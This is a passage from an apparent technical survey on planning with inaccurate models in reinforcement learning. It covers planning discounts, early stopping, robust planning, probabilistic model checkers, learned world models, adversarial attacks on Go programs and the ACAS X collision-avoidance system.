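The averages make the best horizon look shorter than it needs to be, because Jiang and colleagues picked a discount at random when several tied for the lowest loss. If the data were so good that every discount from 0.3 to 0.99 produced the optimal policy, the random choices would average about 0.65, although 0.99 would do just as well. The loss curves are better evidence, because they show directly that planning at 0.99 has a higher loss than planning at an intermediate discount when data are scarce.

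Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found the lowest losses at intermediate discounts. They also calculated the bound for these problems, which required estimating the number of candidate policies. To do this, they drew random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. Their fitted curve rises gradually from 1 policy at a discount of 0 to about 20 at 0.99. The estimate of 20 is probably far too low, since the proof's construction gives at least 256 at 0.99 for typical rewards, and random draws rarely produce the extreme transition probabilities that the proof uses. The undercount has little effect on the bound, which depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies.

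They reported that the bound favours an intermediate discount only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples per state-action pair. (The formula also has a minimum at an intermediate discount with 1,000 samples, but the bound there, at 99% confidence, is 98.3 out of a possible 100.) Even at 900,000 samples the bound is around 50. The measured losses showed the same pattern with a few dozen samples or fewer. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect but is no use for choosing a discount.

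Jiang and colleagues tried choosing the discount by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with two of them at each candidate discount, and evaluated the policies in a model built from the third. Fixed discounts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some data size, while cross-validation came close to the best of them at every size. The method is biased with small samples, because a model built from few observations contains too little randomness. It also can't protect against a change after data collection, because the held-out part also comes from the old environment.

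### Why a shorter horizon helps in some problems

In the two-state example, a smaller planning discount makes the planner more likely to take the risky action. The table shows the average loss when the planner estimates $p$ from 20 trials.

| Planning method | Takes the risky action if falls are at most | Average loss, true $p = 0.05$ | Average loss, true $p = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.9, converged | 1 | 0.237 | 0.289 |
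| Discount 0.85, converged | 2 | 0.068 | 0.499 |
| Discount 0.8, converged | 3 | 0.014 | 0.639 |
| Discount 0.9, 8 backups | 2 | 0.068 | 0.499 |

Looking less far ahead helps if the action with the higher immediate reward is the right one, and hurts otherwise. If both values of $p$ are equally likely, the true discount is the best of the three. In the random MDPs, the immediate reward is a better guide to the right action, because any two actions lead to similar mixtures of states.

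Arumugam and colleagues tested another restriction, in which the planner assumes that the agent will act at random with probability $\epsilon$. Intermediate values of $\epsilon$ gave the lowest loss, and the best value fell as data increased. The curves looked like a mirror image of those for the discount, so the researchers suggested that random actions may also work by shortening the horizon.

The two-state example supports this only when the randomness affects the transitions but not the rewards. If it affects both, the planner still switches at $p = 0.074$ for every $\epsilon$ below 1. If it affects only the transitions, the planner chooses the risky action at $p = 0.10$ once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.19, much as it would with a smaller discount. The experiments altered the transition probabilities.

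They also limited the size of the policy itself in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose optimal policy is unknown. The planner trained a neural network policy inside a learned model. Larger networks kept improving in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual simulator.

### Better models allow longer horizons

In the experiments so far, more data also made the model more accurate, so they can't show whether the extra data or the better accuracy allows a longer horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) kept the amount of data for each task fixed and improved the model another way. The tasks are related MDPs with slightly different transition probabilities. The planner models each one by mixing its observed transition frequencies with the average frequencies from earlier tasks.

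The weight on the earlier tasks depends on $\sigma$, a limit on how far any transition probability departs from its average across tasks. With $m$ samples per state-action pair in task $t$, the weight is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2(1+1/t)\,m + 1}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ and five samples, this is about 0.999, so the planner relies almost entirely on earlier tasks.

One experiment used a sequence of 15 tasks, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount of 0.99, and was repeated 100 times. The best planning discount was below 0.5 in the early tasks and above 0.7 later on, although every task supplied only five new samples per state-action pair. When the tasks were less alike, with $\sigma = 0.047$, the best discount stayed at about 0.5. Model accuracy therefore seems to determine the best discount. In a further test with 600 runs, every method that adapted the planning discount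 from task to task had a lower loss than planning at 0.99 throughout.

### A smaller discount is not the same as early stopping

In the example with $p = 0.10$ in both the model and reality, any planning discount below about 0.87 leads to the risky action, and so does stopping after eight backups. But a smaller discount reduces the weight of every later reward, while early stopping keeps the true weights for a fixed number of steps and replaces everything after that with the starting guess.

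A planner that uses a smaller discount and one that stops early can disagree even when their horizons are about equal. Suppose the true discount is 0.9. The first planner uses a discount of 0.88, which has an effective horizon of about eight steps. The second uses the true discount but stops after eight backups from an initial guess of zero. If the agent can have 0.2 now or 1 in twelve steps, it should wait, because the later reward is worth 0.28 at the true discount. The first planner values that reward at 0.22 and waits, but the second takes the 0.2 because eight backups do not reach twelve steps ahead. If the choice is between 0.55 now and 1 in five steps, waiting is again right, but only the second planner waits.

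The random-MDP experiments of Jiang and colleagues ran value iteration as a perfect planner, so they say nothing about truncation. Arumugam and colleagues left early stopping to future work. (Their count of candidate policies did use only ten backups, which at a discount of 0.99 is well short of convergence.)

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to testing truncated planning with a wrong model. It used UCT, a tree search that simulates many futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising actions, to plan for RockSample, a task in which a robot on a 7-by-8 map decides which rocks to examine and collect. The simulator was accurate, but the planner had to estimate the results of each action from a limited number of simulations. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best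 depth rose with the number of simulations. Limiting the depth truncates planning, and the errors from too few simulations are a form of model error. But these errors change at every decision, whereas those from a fixed wrong model recur.

The simulations of linear controllers described earlier also varied the planning horizon in wrong models, and the best horizon was usually either the shortest or the longest tested.

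### Nominal and robust planning at every number of iterations

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, September 2026) directly tests early stopping under a wrong model. It compares a robust planner with a nominal one, which plans in a single model from the middle of the uncertainty set, and records the chosen policy at every budget $N$ from 1 to 16,384. The planner first runs $N$ backups, then makes $N$ more updates, each of which blends a new backup with the result of the first $N$. The aim is to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, and the highest achievable average can depend on the starting state.

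Three models with three to six states each offer one choice between two actions. Because the models are so small, Wang and Atia could calculate the exact worst-case average of either choice. At the largest budget, both planners had nearly converged on their own objectives, with these results:

| Model | Worst-case average, nominal planner | Worst-case average, robust planner | Worst-case loss of nominal planner | Cost of robust choice if the nominal model is right |
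|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small chance of leaving a state | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rewards that alternate | −1 | −3/40 | 37/40 | 0.075 |
| Safe or risky action | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

More computation didn't help the nominal planner in any of the three models. In the first and third, the planner made the robustly worse choice at every budget. In the second, it made the better choice for $N$ from 1 to 3 and the worse one from 4 onwards, so stopping early protected against a wrong model in that case.

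It did so because of the order of the rewards in the nominal model, not because of caution. In that model, the better action leads with probability 0.6 to a pair of states whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1. Otherwise it leads to a permanent reward of 1 or −1. Its average reward is −0.075 per step, while the other action averages zero. Over a short horizon, the first reward of 1 can outweigh this negative average. Stopping ordinary value iteration after 1, 3, 5 or 7 backups would therefore favour the better action, but stopping after 2, 4 or 6, or at any point from 8 onwards, would not.

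Early stopping also harmed the robust planner. In the first model, the risky action gives an immediate reward of 10 and, in the worst case, a reward of −2 at every step afterward. The robust planner chose the risky action at $N = 1$ and $N = 2$, and chose correctly at every larger budget.

Another test used a problem outside the conditions of their convergence theorem. The agent can enter a system with a long-run average reward of 0, which is the right choice, or leave for a permanent loss of 0.05 per step. Among power-of-two budgets, the robust planner chose correctly at 2, wrongly from 4 to 128, and correctly again from 256 up. When the permanent loss was 0.02 per step, it chose wrongly at every tested budget up to 2,048. Early iterations underestimate the system's average reward, and the planner takes longer to identify the better choice when the two are closer in value.

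Wang and Atia designed these models so that the nominal planner would favour the fragile action. The losses show what can happen, but not how often.

### Wrong answers from verification software

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that calculate quantities such as the probability that a system fails. For a small enough model, exact arithmetic gives the correct answer to check their results against. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) names two of these programs, PRISM and Storm, that use value iteration by default. Value iteration usually stops once the last change is below a set tolerance, which is the rule that failed earlier in the example with state W.

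In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues cite findings that implementations of value iteration can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. *Sound Value Iteration* notes that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as invented cases.

An invented example shows how an error of this size arises. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads ten times in a row, which is certain to happen eventually. The state is the current run of heads, and the values of all runs shorter than ten start at 0. The first backup raises the value of a run of nine to 1/2, the second raises the value of a run of eight to 1/4, and so on, each changing only one value. The tenth raises the value of the starting state from 0 to 1/1,024. This change is smaller than 0.001, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.001 stops and reports a probability of about 0.001 instead of 1.

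Measuring the change relative to the current value delays stopping until roughly the 800th backup. The reported probability is then about 0.33, still only a third of the correct value.

Interval iteration, the method with one sequence from below and one from above, gives a correct answer here but needs about 14,000 rounds to bring the gap down to 0.001. Other methods get a guarantee for less. *Sound Value Iteration* runs a second calculation beside the usual one. Let $x(s)$ be the probability of success within $k$ steps from state $s$, and $y(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. If $u$ is the highest success probability of any undecided state, then in the state where it occurs

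$$u \le x + y\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le \frac{x}{1-y}.$$

For a process without choices, the largest such ratio over all states is therefore an upper bound on the success probability, and the smallest is a lower bound by the same argument. In the coin example, the ratio is 1 in every state after ten backups, so the method gives the exact answer when the usual rule gives 0.001. This is an easy case for the method because every run that ends is a success. When some runs end in failure, the ratios usually take longer to agree.

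Optimistic value iteration instead guesses an upper bound by adding a small margin to the current values, then checks the guess with a backup. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. In the coin example, adding 0.001 after ten backups gives the starting state 0.00198. The next backup raises this to 0.00246, so the guess fails the check and the method continues.

Even these methods assume exact arithmetic. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) reports that a computer's default rounding can make interval iteration return incorrect results. An upper bound that is rounded down can fall below the true probability. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up avoids this.

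In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks with two model checkers. They recommend value iteration or its optimistic version as a sensible default, though only the optimistic version comes with a guarantee. Most entrants in tool competitions use variants of value iteration, even though it can take exponentially many steps in the worst case and linear programming solves the same problems in polynomial time.

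### What random problems leave out

Most of the evidence for shorter horizons comes from one family of random MDPs. Each action in them can lead to half of the states, so the current choice has little influence on where the agent will be a few steps later. In the MDP whose losses Jiang and colleagues plotted, planning lost no more than about 5 at any discount, though values can be as high as 100, so even a planner that ignored the future did fairly well.

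A low planning discount can do much more harm in a structured problem than in the random MDPs. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect 0.01 per step, or walk down a corridor for 20 steps without reward and then collect 1 per step. At the true discount of 0.99, staying is worth 1 and walking is worth 81.8. With a planning discount of 0.6, which is typical of the best values in the random MDPs, the planner values staying at 0.025 and walking at 0.00009. The agent therefore stays and loses 80.8 in true value, even with a perfect model.

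Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from shallow planning when the model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions. Jiang et al. also tested their bounds on randomly generated MDPs, where such losses tend to be small.

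The random MDPs had only 20 state-action pairs, so even the smallest data sets contained a few observations of most of them. Where a pair was missing, Jiang and colleagues assumed a reward of 0.5 and equal chances of reaching every state. In a problem with a million states, the same amount of data would miss almost every pair, and the policy would depend mainly on such assumptions. A planner for a problem of that size needs a model that generalises from the states in the data to similar ones. Such a model is likely to have similar errors across whole groups of states, whereas the errors for different state-action pairs in the random MDPs were nearly independent.

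## Experiments with learned models and neural networks

A simulated robot has too many possible states to list in a table, so experimenters train a neural network to predict what each action will do. Nobody can compute $V^*$ for such a problem, so they report either the return (the total reward in an episode) or the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal.

### How far the theory applies

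Most of these planners search for a short sequence of actions from the current state, often with the cross-entropy method, rather than running value iteration. The planner draws random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with the learned model, keeps the few that score best, and draws a new batch similar to those. After several rounds, it carries out the start of the best sequence and plans again from the state it observes.

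Parts of the theory still apply. The simulation lemma also limits the error in the predicted reward of a fixed action sequence, because such a sequence is a simple kind of policy. If every candidate sequence's score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen one is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, for the same reason as with a greedy policy. Some planners add a learned estimate of all later reward to the end of each sequence, which has the same role as $V_0$ in truncated planning.

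However, this guarantee only compares the chosen sequence with the best one the planner drew. The L1 bounds are vacuous for a network that predicts a single next position, as they were for the robot that moves one metre. The limit $L$ in the Wasserstein bound is hard to establish for a neural network.

### Better prediction, worse planning

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in 2026, compresses camera images into 192 numbers and predicts how an action changes them. In TwoRoom, one of its test tasks, an agent has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the system and compared three checkpoints (sets of trained weights): the released one, an early reproduction with several data-processing mistakes, and a corrected reproduction. All three used the same planner on the same 50 episodes for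 each type of goal.

In the table, a one-step error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves. The goals are positions from 25 or 100 steps later in a recorded trajectory.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Frames of context | 25-step goals, limit of 50 steps | 100-step goals, limit of 50 steps | 100-step goals, limit of 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
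| Released | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with accuracy for the near goals, but the least accurate model, the early reproduction, did best by far on the distant ones. With the 50-step limit, the released checkpoint failed on 23 distant goals that the early reproduction reached, and reached only 2 that the early reproduction missed. For the corrected reproduction, the counts were 18 and 1. Both accurate models tended to overshoot. They finished 117 and 123 units from the goal on average, in an arena about 192 units across. The early reproduction finished 41 units away on average, and random actions finished 111 units away.

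Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would therefore have given 20% success on distant goals instead of 54%. Singh writes that this rule would have picked the worst of the three models, but the released checkpoint scored lower, at 12%. However, 50 episodes are too few to distinguish 12% from 20%.

The sample is also too small to establish the ranking on near goals, where the difference between 94% and 84% comes from five episodes. The reversal on distant goals has more support. In another test with 220 episodes, the early reproduction reached 60% or 68% of the distant goals, depending on how the planner scaled its actions, and the corrected one reached 18%. A planner that knew the true positions reached all 220, so all the goals were reachable.

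The cause of the reversal is unclear. The two accurate models predict from the last three frames, while the early reproduction predicts from only one. Singh points out that three checkpoints cannot separate the effect of context length from that of accuracy. The two reproductions also differed in learning rate and other training settings, and Singh trained each from a single random seed.

One untested explanation is that an accurate model makes extreme actions look clearly best, while a vague one favours moderate actions. The planner scores a sequence only by how close its last predicted state is to the goal, which does little to discourage extreme actions earlier in the sequence. If this explanation is right, the early reproduction did well because two errors offset each other. Two errors also offset each other in the two-state example, where a planner that stopped early in a pessimistic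 model made the right choice.

The bounds allow such a reversal. Each plan covers five blocks of five steps, so for a distant goal the planner relies on its distance measure to account for everything after step 25. Better one-step prediction does not correct that measure. The reported error is also an average over recorded clips, while the search may favour actions that the recordings rarely contain. Even the worst-case error $\varepsilon_T$ ranked models incorrectly in the two-state example.

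Success rates also depend heavily on the test settings. The LeWorldModel paper and its released code specify different goal distances and step limits. The released checkpoint reached 14% of goals under the paper's settings and 84% under the code's. Small changes to the model can also change the outcome of a single episode. When Singh recalibrated one layer of a reproduction, its prediction loss changed by less than 2%, but the result changed in 7 of 50 episodes.

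### Planning further ahead with the same model

The TwoRoom checkpoints differed in several ways at once, but a test in *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon and kept the trained weights fixed. The system learns a model of a simulated machine from 100,000 steps of experience. Its planner normally looks six steps ahead, adds a learned estimate of the value beyond those steps, and replans at every step.

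| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps | Squared prediction error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% | 7.30 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% | 9.45 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% | 11.55 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% | 14.05 |

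Planning 20 steps ahead also took three to five times as long as planning six.

The gains at 12 and 14 steps, 4.7 on Cartpole and 11.8 on Cheetah, may be due to chance. The standard deviations across three training runs at the normal horizon were 3.8 and 8.4, respectively. The paper gives no standard deviations for the other horizons, and picking the best horizon after seeing the returns favours horizons whose runs happened to go well. The collapse on Finger Spin is far too large to be due to chance.

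The result resembles the trade-off that Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter found for linear systems, where each extra step relies less on the terminal estimate but adds model error. On Finger Spin, the squared prediction error grows from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after 20. But the size of the error does not predict the size of the fall in return. Reacher has a larger error at 20 steps and lost only 16%. (Each trained model has its own learned coordinates, so errors on different tasks are only roughly comparable.)

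Besides model error, a poorer search may explain some of the decline. The planner used the same number of candidates for 20-step sequences as for six-step ones, although the longer sequences contain more than three times as many actions. The weights also came from training with a six-step planner, which may favour that horizon.

Another test in *HaM-World* measured how well the model ranks candidate action sequences. From each of 600 starting states, two learned models scored the same 64 sequences, and the simulator then showed which sequence was actually best. The HaM-World model ranked that sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the model of TD-MPC2, an established planner of the same kind, and 1.6% for guessing.

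Because the best of the 64 sequences is known, this test measures the loss directly. On average, the sequence with the highest predicted reward earned 0.33 less than the best one with HaM-World and 0.67 less with TD-MPC2. The average errors in predicted reward were 0.19 and 0.61, respectively. Both losses are below twice the average error, and the theorem's bound is higher still because it uses the largest error among the candidates.

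The paper also reports that HaM-World earned the highest return of five systems under each of 12 changes made to the environment after training. On Finger Spin, making the spinner 50% heavier cut HaM-World's return by 17%, while delaying every action by two steps cut it by 71%. A delay changes more than the transition probabilities, because what happens next also depends on earlier actions that have not yet taken effect.

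A policy can earn a high return after a change and still have lost much of its original return. On Reacher, TD-MPC2 averaged 132 under the changed conditions and 105 under the original ones. The original figure had a standard deviation of 52 over three runs, so the changes probably did not improve the policy. Averaged over both tasks, TD-MPC2 kept 99% of its original return and HaM-World kept 86%, which reverses their ranking by return after the changes. However, this result depends on the noisy Reacher figure of 105.

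### Training a model for the policies that will use it

A planner searches for policies that do well in the model, including policies that do well only because the model is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore argue against training models for average accuracy. They look for the model that minimises the largest evaluation error over all the policies of interest:

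$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_{\pi}\, \left| V^\pi_{M} - V^\pi_{\hat M} \right|.$$

If this largest error is $\Delta$, the best policy in the model loses at most $2\Delta$ in the real environment, by the same three-part split as before.

The choice of objective matters most when the network is too small to model everything. Suppose a television showing static is in view of a robot's camera. A network trained to predict images may use much of its capacity to model the static. The new objective does not reward modeling it, because the static does not affect the value of any policy.

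Even this objective can rank models in the wrong order. In the two-state example, every model gives the correct value for always-safe, so only the error in the value of always-risky counts. When the true $p$ is 0.07, a model with $p = 0.01$ gets that value wrong by 3.04 but causes no loss. When the true $p$ is 0.08, a model with $p = 0.07$ gets it wrong by only 0.32 but causes a loss of 0.186.

Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues derive a bound that is easier to work with. They define an Error-MDP, in which an agent acts in the real environment and its reward at each step is the model's prediction error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. An ordinary learning algorithm can search for the policy that collects the most discounted error. The largest evaluation error is at most $\gamma L$ times the discounted error that this policy collects, where $L$ limits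 how quickly values in the model change from state to state.

The bound is exact in the two-state example with $p = 0.05$ in the model and 0.10 in reality. Let A and F be one unit apart. The model's prediction is off by 0.05 for the risky action and exactly right for the safe one, so the error-seeking agent always takes the risk. It makes 5.263 discounted visits to A and collects a total error of 0.263. Values in the model differ by at most 6.897 between A and F, so the bound is

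$$0.9 \times 6.897 \times 0.263 = 1.633,$$

which is the actual evaluation error, apart from rounding. The tight version of the simulation lemma gave 3.10, because it knows only the largest one-step error and not how often a policy meets it.

In practice, a second network, called a critic, looks for differences between real and predicted transitions. The system gathers more data where the critic finds large differences, retrains the model and repeats the process. This should also lower the concentrability coefficient, since the new data come from places where a policy could exploit the model. However, the method gives up part of the original aim, because errors in predicting the static count as errors in the Error-MDP even though they change no policy's value.

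Dann and colleagues first tested prediction on five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. The new method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. The average error fell on four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 on Pendulum, where the model improved in the sensitive regions but got worse elsewhere. The ordinary model was trained only on the initial data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra samples rather than the new objective.

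The second test measured policy performance. Each system learned a model from a million steps in an environment, and a new policy was then trained entirely inside that model. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the baseline failed on three. The baseline had gathered its data by seeking reward, so the systems differed in their data as well as in how they trained the model. The "real" environments were standard simulated tasks, so the test did not include the unmodelled effects of a physical machine.

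Looking for errors too aggressively can reduce the benefit. On the Hopper task, the error in sensitive regions was 0.140 with ordinary training, 0.119 when newly gathered samples could get up to ten times the normal weight, and 0.077 when the limit was three times. Looking for errors can also be unsafe when the data come from a real system. In the two-state example, the error-seeking agent keeps taking the risky action until it falls into F.

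### Fitted values that get worse with more data

Neural networks can also cause problems without any search or choice of policy. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) studied how well one can evaluate a fixed policy from recorded data in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman backup for that policy and fits each result by regression. To give the method good features, they took them from networks already trained on the same task and fitted only a linear function of those features.

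In one experiment on a simulated walking task, adding two million samples from random behaviour to a million samples from the policy being evaluated made the value estimates worse. Poor coverage cannot explain this, because the policy's own samples still made up a third of the data. The concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more common any state-action pair is under the policy than in the data, was therefore at most about 3.

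The cause lies in how the regression combines with the backups. Let $e_t$ be the error in the fitted weights after $t$ rounds. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the analysis by Wang and colleagues amounts to

$$e_t = \gamma L\, e_{t-1} + b,$$

where $b$ comes from limited data and regularisation, and the matrix $L$ depends on the features and on the mixture of data. If multiplying by $\gamma L$ keeps enlarging some part of the error, that part grows geometrically with the number of rounds.

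The earlier example with estimated values $\theta$ and $2\theta$ shows how extra data can have this effect. With data only from the second state, where the policy ends up, $L = 1$ and the error shrinks. If a share $w$ of the data comes from the first state instead,

$$L = \frac{4-2w}{4-3w},$$

and the error grows once $w$ exceeds one third. With twice as many records from the first state as from the second, each round multiplies the error by 1.2, so after 20 rounds it is 38 times as large. Every added record is correct.

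Wang and colleagues found that errors grew substantially across six tasks, even after they tuned the method's settings, and concluded that the method was stable only when the data came from behaviour very close to the policy's own. They cited successes in learning from recorded data and did not conclude that it is impossible. Their experiments measured errors in predicted values rather than lost reward, and inaccurate values can still rank actions correctly. The reweighting method that van der Laan and Kallus proposed in 2025 addresses this kind of instability if the weights are accurate enough.

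### Go programs and unfamiliar play

In Go, the program's model of the board is exactly right, because the rules determine the position after each move. Its errors come from its learned estimates of who is winning, its limited search, and its predictions of the opponent's moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

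The opponent won by leading KataGo into forming large circular groups of stones, not by playing Go well in general. KataGo judged these groups to be safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to win in the same way without a computer's help. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

This fits the theory of truncated planning. With discounting, each extra step of search reduces the effect of an error in the final estimate. Go has no discounting, because a win is worth the same however late it comes, so deeper search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, in which the positions it misjudges were rare. Its average error over those games could be tiny and still be a poor predictor of how it plays against an opponent that steers towards the positions with the largest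 errors.

Training on such positions has not solved the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat all the defended programs. The repeated rounds resemble the method of Dann and colleagues, which also finds weaknesses and retrains. Their proof that it converges assumes that both sides learn almost as well, on average, as the best fixed choice in hindsight, which neural network training does not guarantee.

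## Evidence from aviation, power systems and medicine

Most of the evidence on policies for airliners, power stations and intensive care comes from simulators and old records, because researchers cannot test these policies as freely as they can test a Go program.

### A table of advisories for pilots

Large transport aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Engineers developed its rules by hand over decades. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, computed the rules from a model instead. Their work for the US Federal Aviation Administration led to ACAS X, the agency's next-generation system.

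In their simplest model, a state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the number of seconds until they pass each other, and the current advisory. A grid over these quantities has 8.7 million states. Every second, the system can stay silent, advise a climb or descent, or strengthen or reverse an earlier advisory. A near-collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, so an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than about one percentage point. (In three dimensions, a near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.)

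Truncation causes no loss in this model. The countdown starts at 40 seconds or less and falls by one each second, so 40 backups give the exact values for the grid. The whole computation takes less than a minute. The grid causes some error in the backups, because real altitudes and speeds fall between its points. Such errors could matter in close decisions, as in one example encounter where advising a descent had an expected cost of 0.012 and staying silent 0.013.

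Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first simulated a million head-on encounters using the same model they had planned with. The computed policy allowed 3 near-collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and alerted in 31% fewer encounters. This is the most favourable test for the computed policy, because the simulator shares all the planner's assumptions.

### When aircraft, pilots and sensors differ from the model

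The planner treats vertical accelerations as random, with a fixed typical size. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos planned with a typical size of 8 feet per second squared and simulated values from 0 to 15. The alert rate was lowest when the simulation matched the model. Safety got worse when accelerations were larger than planned, but the computed policy did better than TCAS at every value.

A harder test used encounters from a model that was fitted to nine months of radar recordings and represents aircraft motion quite differently. The test also included a robust planner that used the worst of three acceleration sizes in each backup.

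| Policy | Cost of an alert | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 113 | 92.9% |
| Planned with one model | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
| Robust | 0.10 | 29 | 83.1% |

The computed policies were much safer than TCAS even though their model had the wrong structure. The benefit of robust planning is less clear. With the same penalty for alerting, it led to two thirds fewer near-collisions than planning with one model, but also to more alerts. Planning with one model and a lower penalty might have had a similar effect. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report that, with the higher penalty, near-collisions fell by an order of magnitude relative to TCAS, but their figures show a factor of about four.

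In the first planner's model, every pilot also responds to an initial advisory after exactly five seconds. The resulting policy issues no initial advisory in the last five seconds before the aircraft pass, because the modeled pilot could not react in time. A real pilot might react sooner. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore built models in which the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding at each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about 16% of modeled pilots take ten seconds or longer.

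They tested policies planned with fixed and random delays on 500,000 encounters. The policy planned for a fixed delay allowed more near-collisions when the simulated pilots were unpredictable, while the policies planned for random delays were less sensitive to the pilots' behavior. The results appear only as bars without numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, likewise warn that pilots who depart from the fixed response can make the system less safe in flight.

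Sensor errors are another source of mismatch. The computed table gives the cost of each action in a known state, but the aircraft has only noisy measurements, so the system averages the costs over the states that the measurements make likely. This ignores any uncertainty that will remain after the next second. The next test used typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing, the direction to the other aircraft.

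| Simulated encounters | Policy | Near-collisions per million, perfect sensor | Near-collisions per million, noisy sensor | Alerts, perfect sensor | Alerts, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random accelerations | Computed | 1 | 29 | 71.6% | 75.1% |
| Random accelerations | TCAS | 61 | 75 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fitted to radar data | Computed | 61 | 70 | 11.6% | 20.1% |
| Fitted to radar data | TCAS | 154 | 143 | 46.6% | 50.3% |

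The computed policy still outperformed TCAS, but noise degraded its performance more. With random accelerations, it lost most of its safety advantage. In the encounters based on radar data, its alert rate nearly doubled. The computed policy relies on bearing to judge whether the aircraft will pass at a safe distance, while TCAS makes little use of it. With the noisy sensor and random accelerations, a simpler version of the policy that used only distance and closing speed allowed 8 near-collisions per million instead of 29, but it alerted in 90% of encounters.

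### Proving that an advisory is safe

Even millions of simulations can miss a dangerous case. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), checking every case directly is infeasible because the core table of ACAS X produces at least half a trillion cases. Researchers have instead proved which starting positions are safe for a given advisory. If the table issues the advisory in one of those positions, the proof covers that case without simulation.

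Such a region depends on how quickly the pilot responds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will pass in 11 seconds, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If that pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the climbing aircraft will be about 111 feet above the other when they pass, which is enough to avoid a near-collision. If the pilot waits ten seconds, it will be only 4 feet above.

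*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs hold only under assumptions about factors such as the pilot's reaction time. It also describes two ways to write a safe region. The first states that the aircraft must always stay far enough apart, which makes the proof simpler but is too slow to check in flight. The second divides the space into cases that a controller can check quickly. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that one of these proofs took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to generate the second form automatically.

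The 2021 work on ACAS X also relaxed an assumption about who makes decisions, by using a mathematical game in which the pilots of both aircraft choose independently. The proofs thus cover more situations than before, but they establish only that an advisory is safe, not that it was necessary or that the table has the lowest expected cost.

### Hydropower planned on a simplified network

The operator of a power system with reservoirs must decide how much water to use now and how much to save. An operator who uses too much may have to burn expensive fuel later, and one who saves too much may have to spill water in a wet season.

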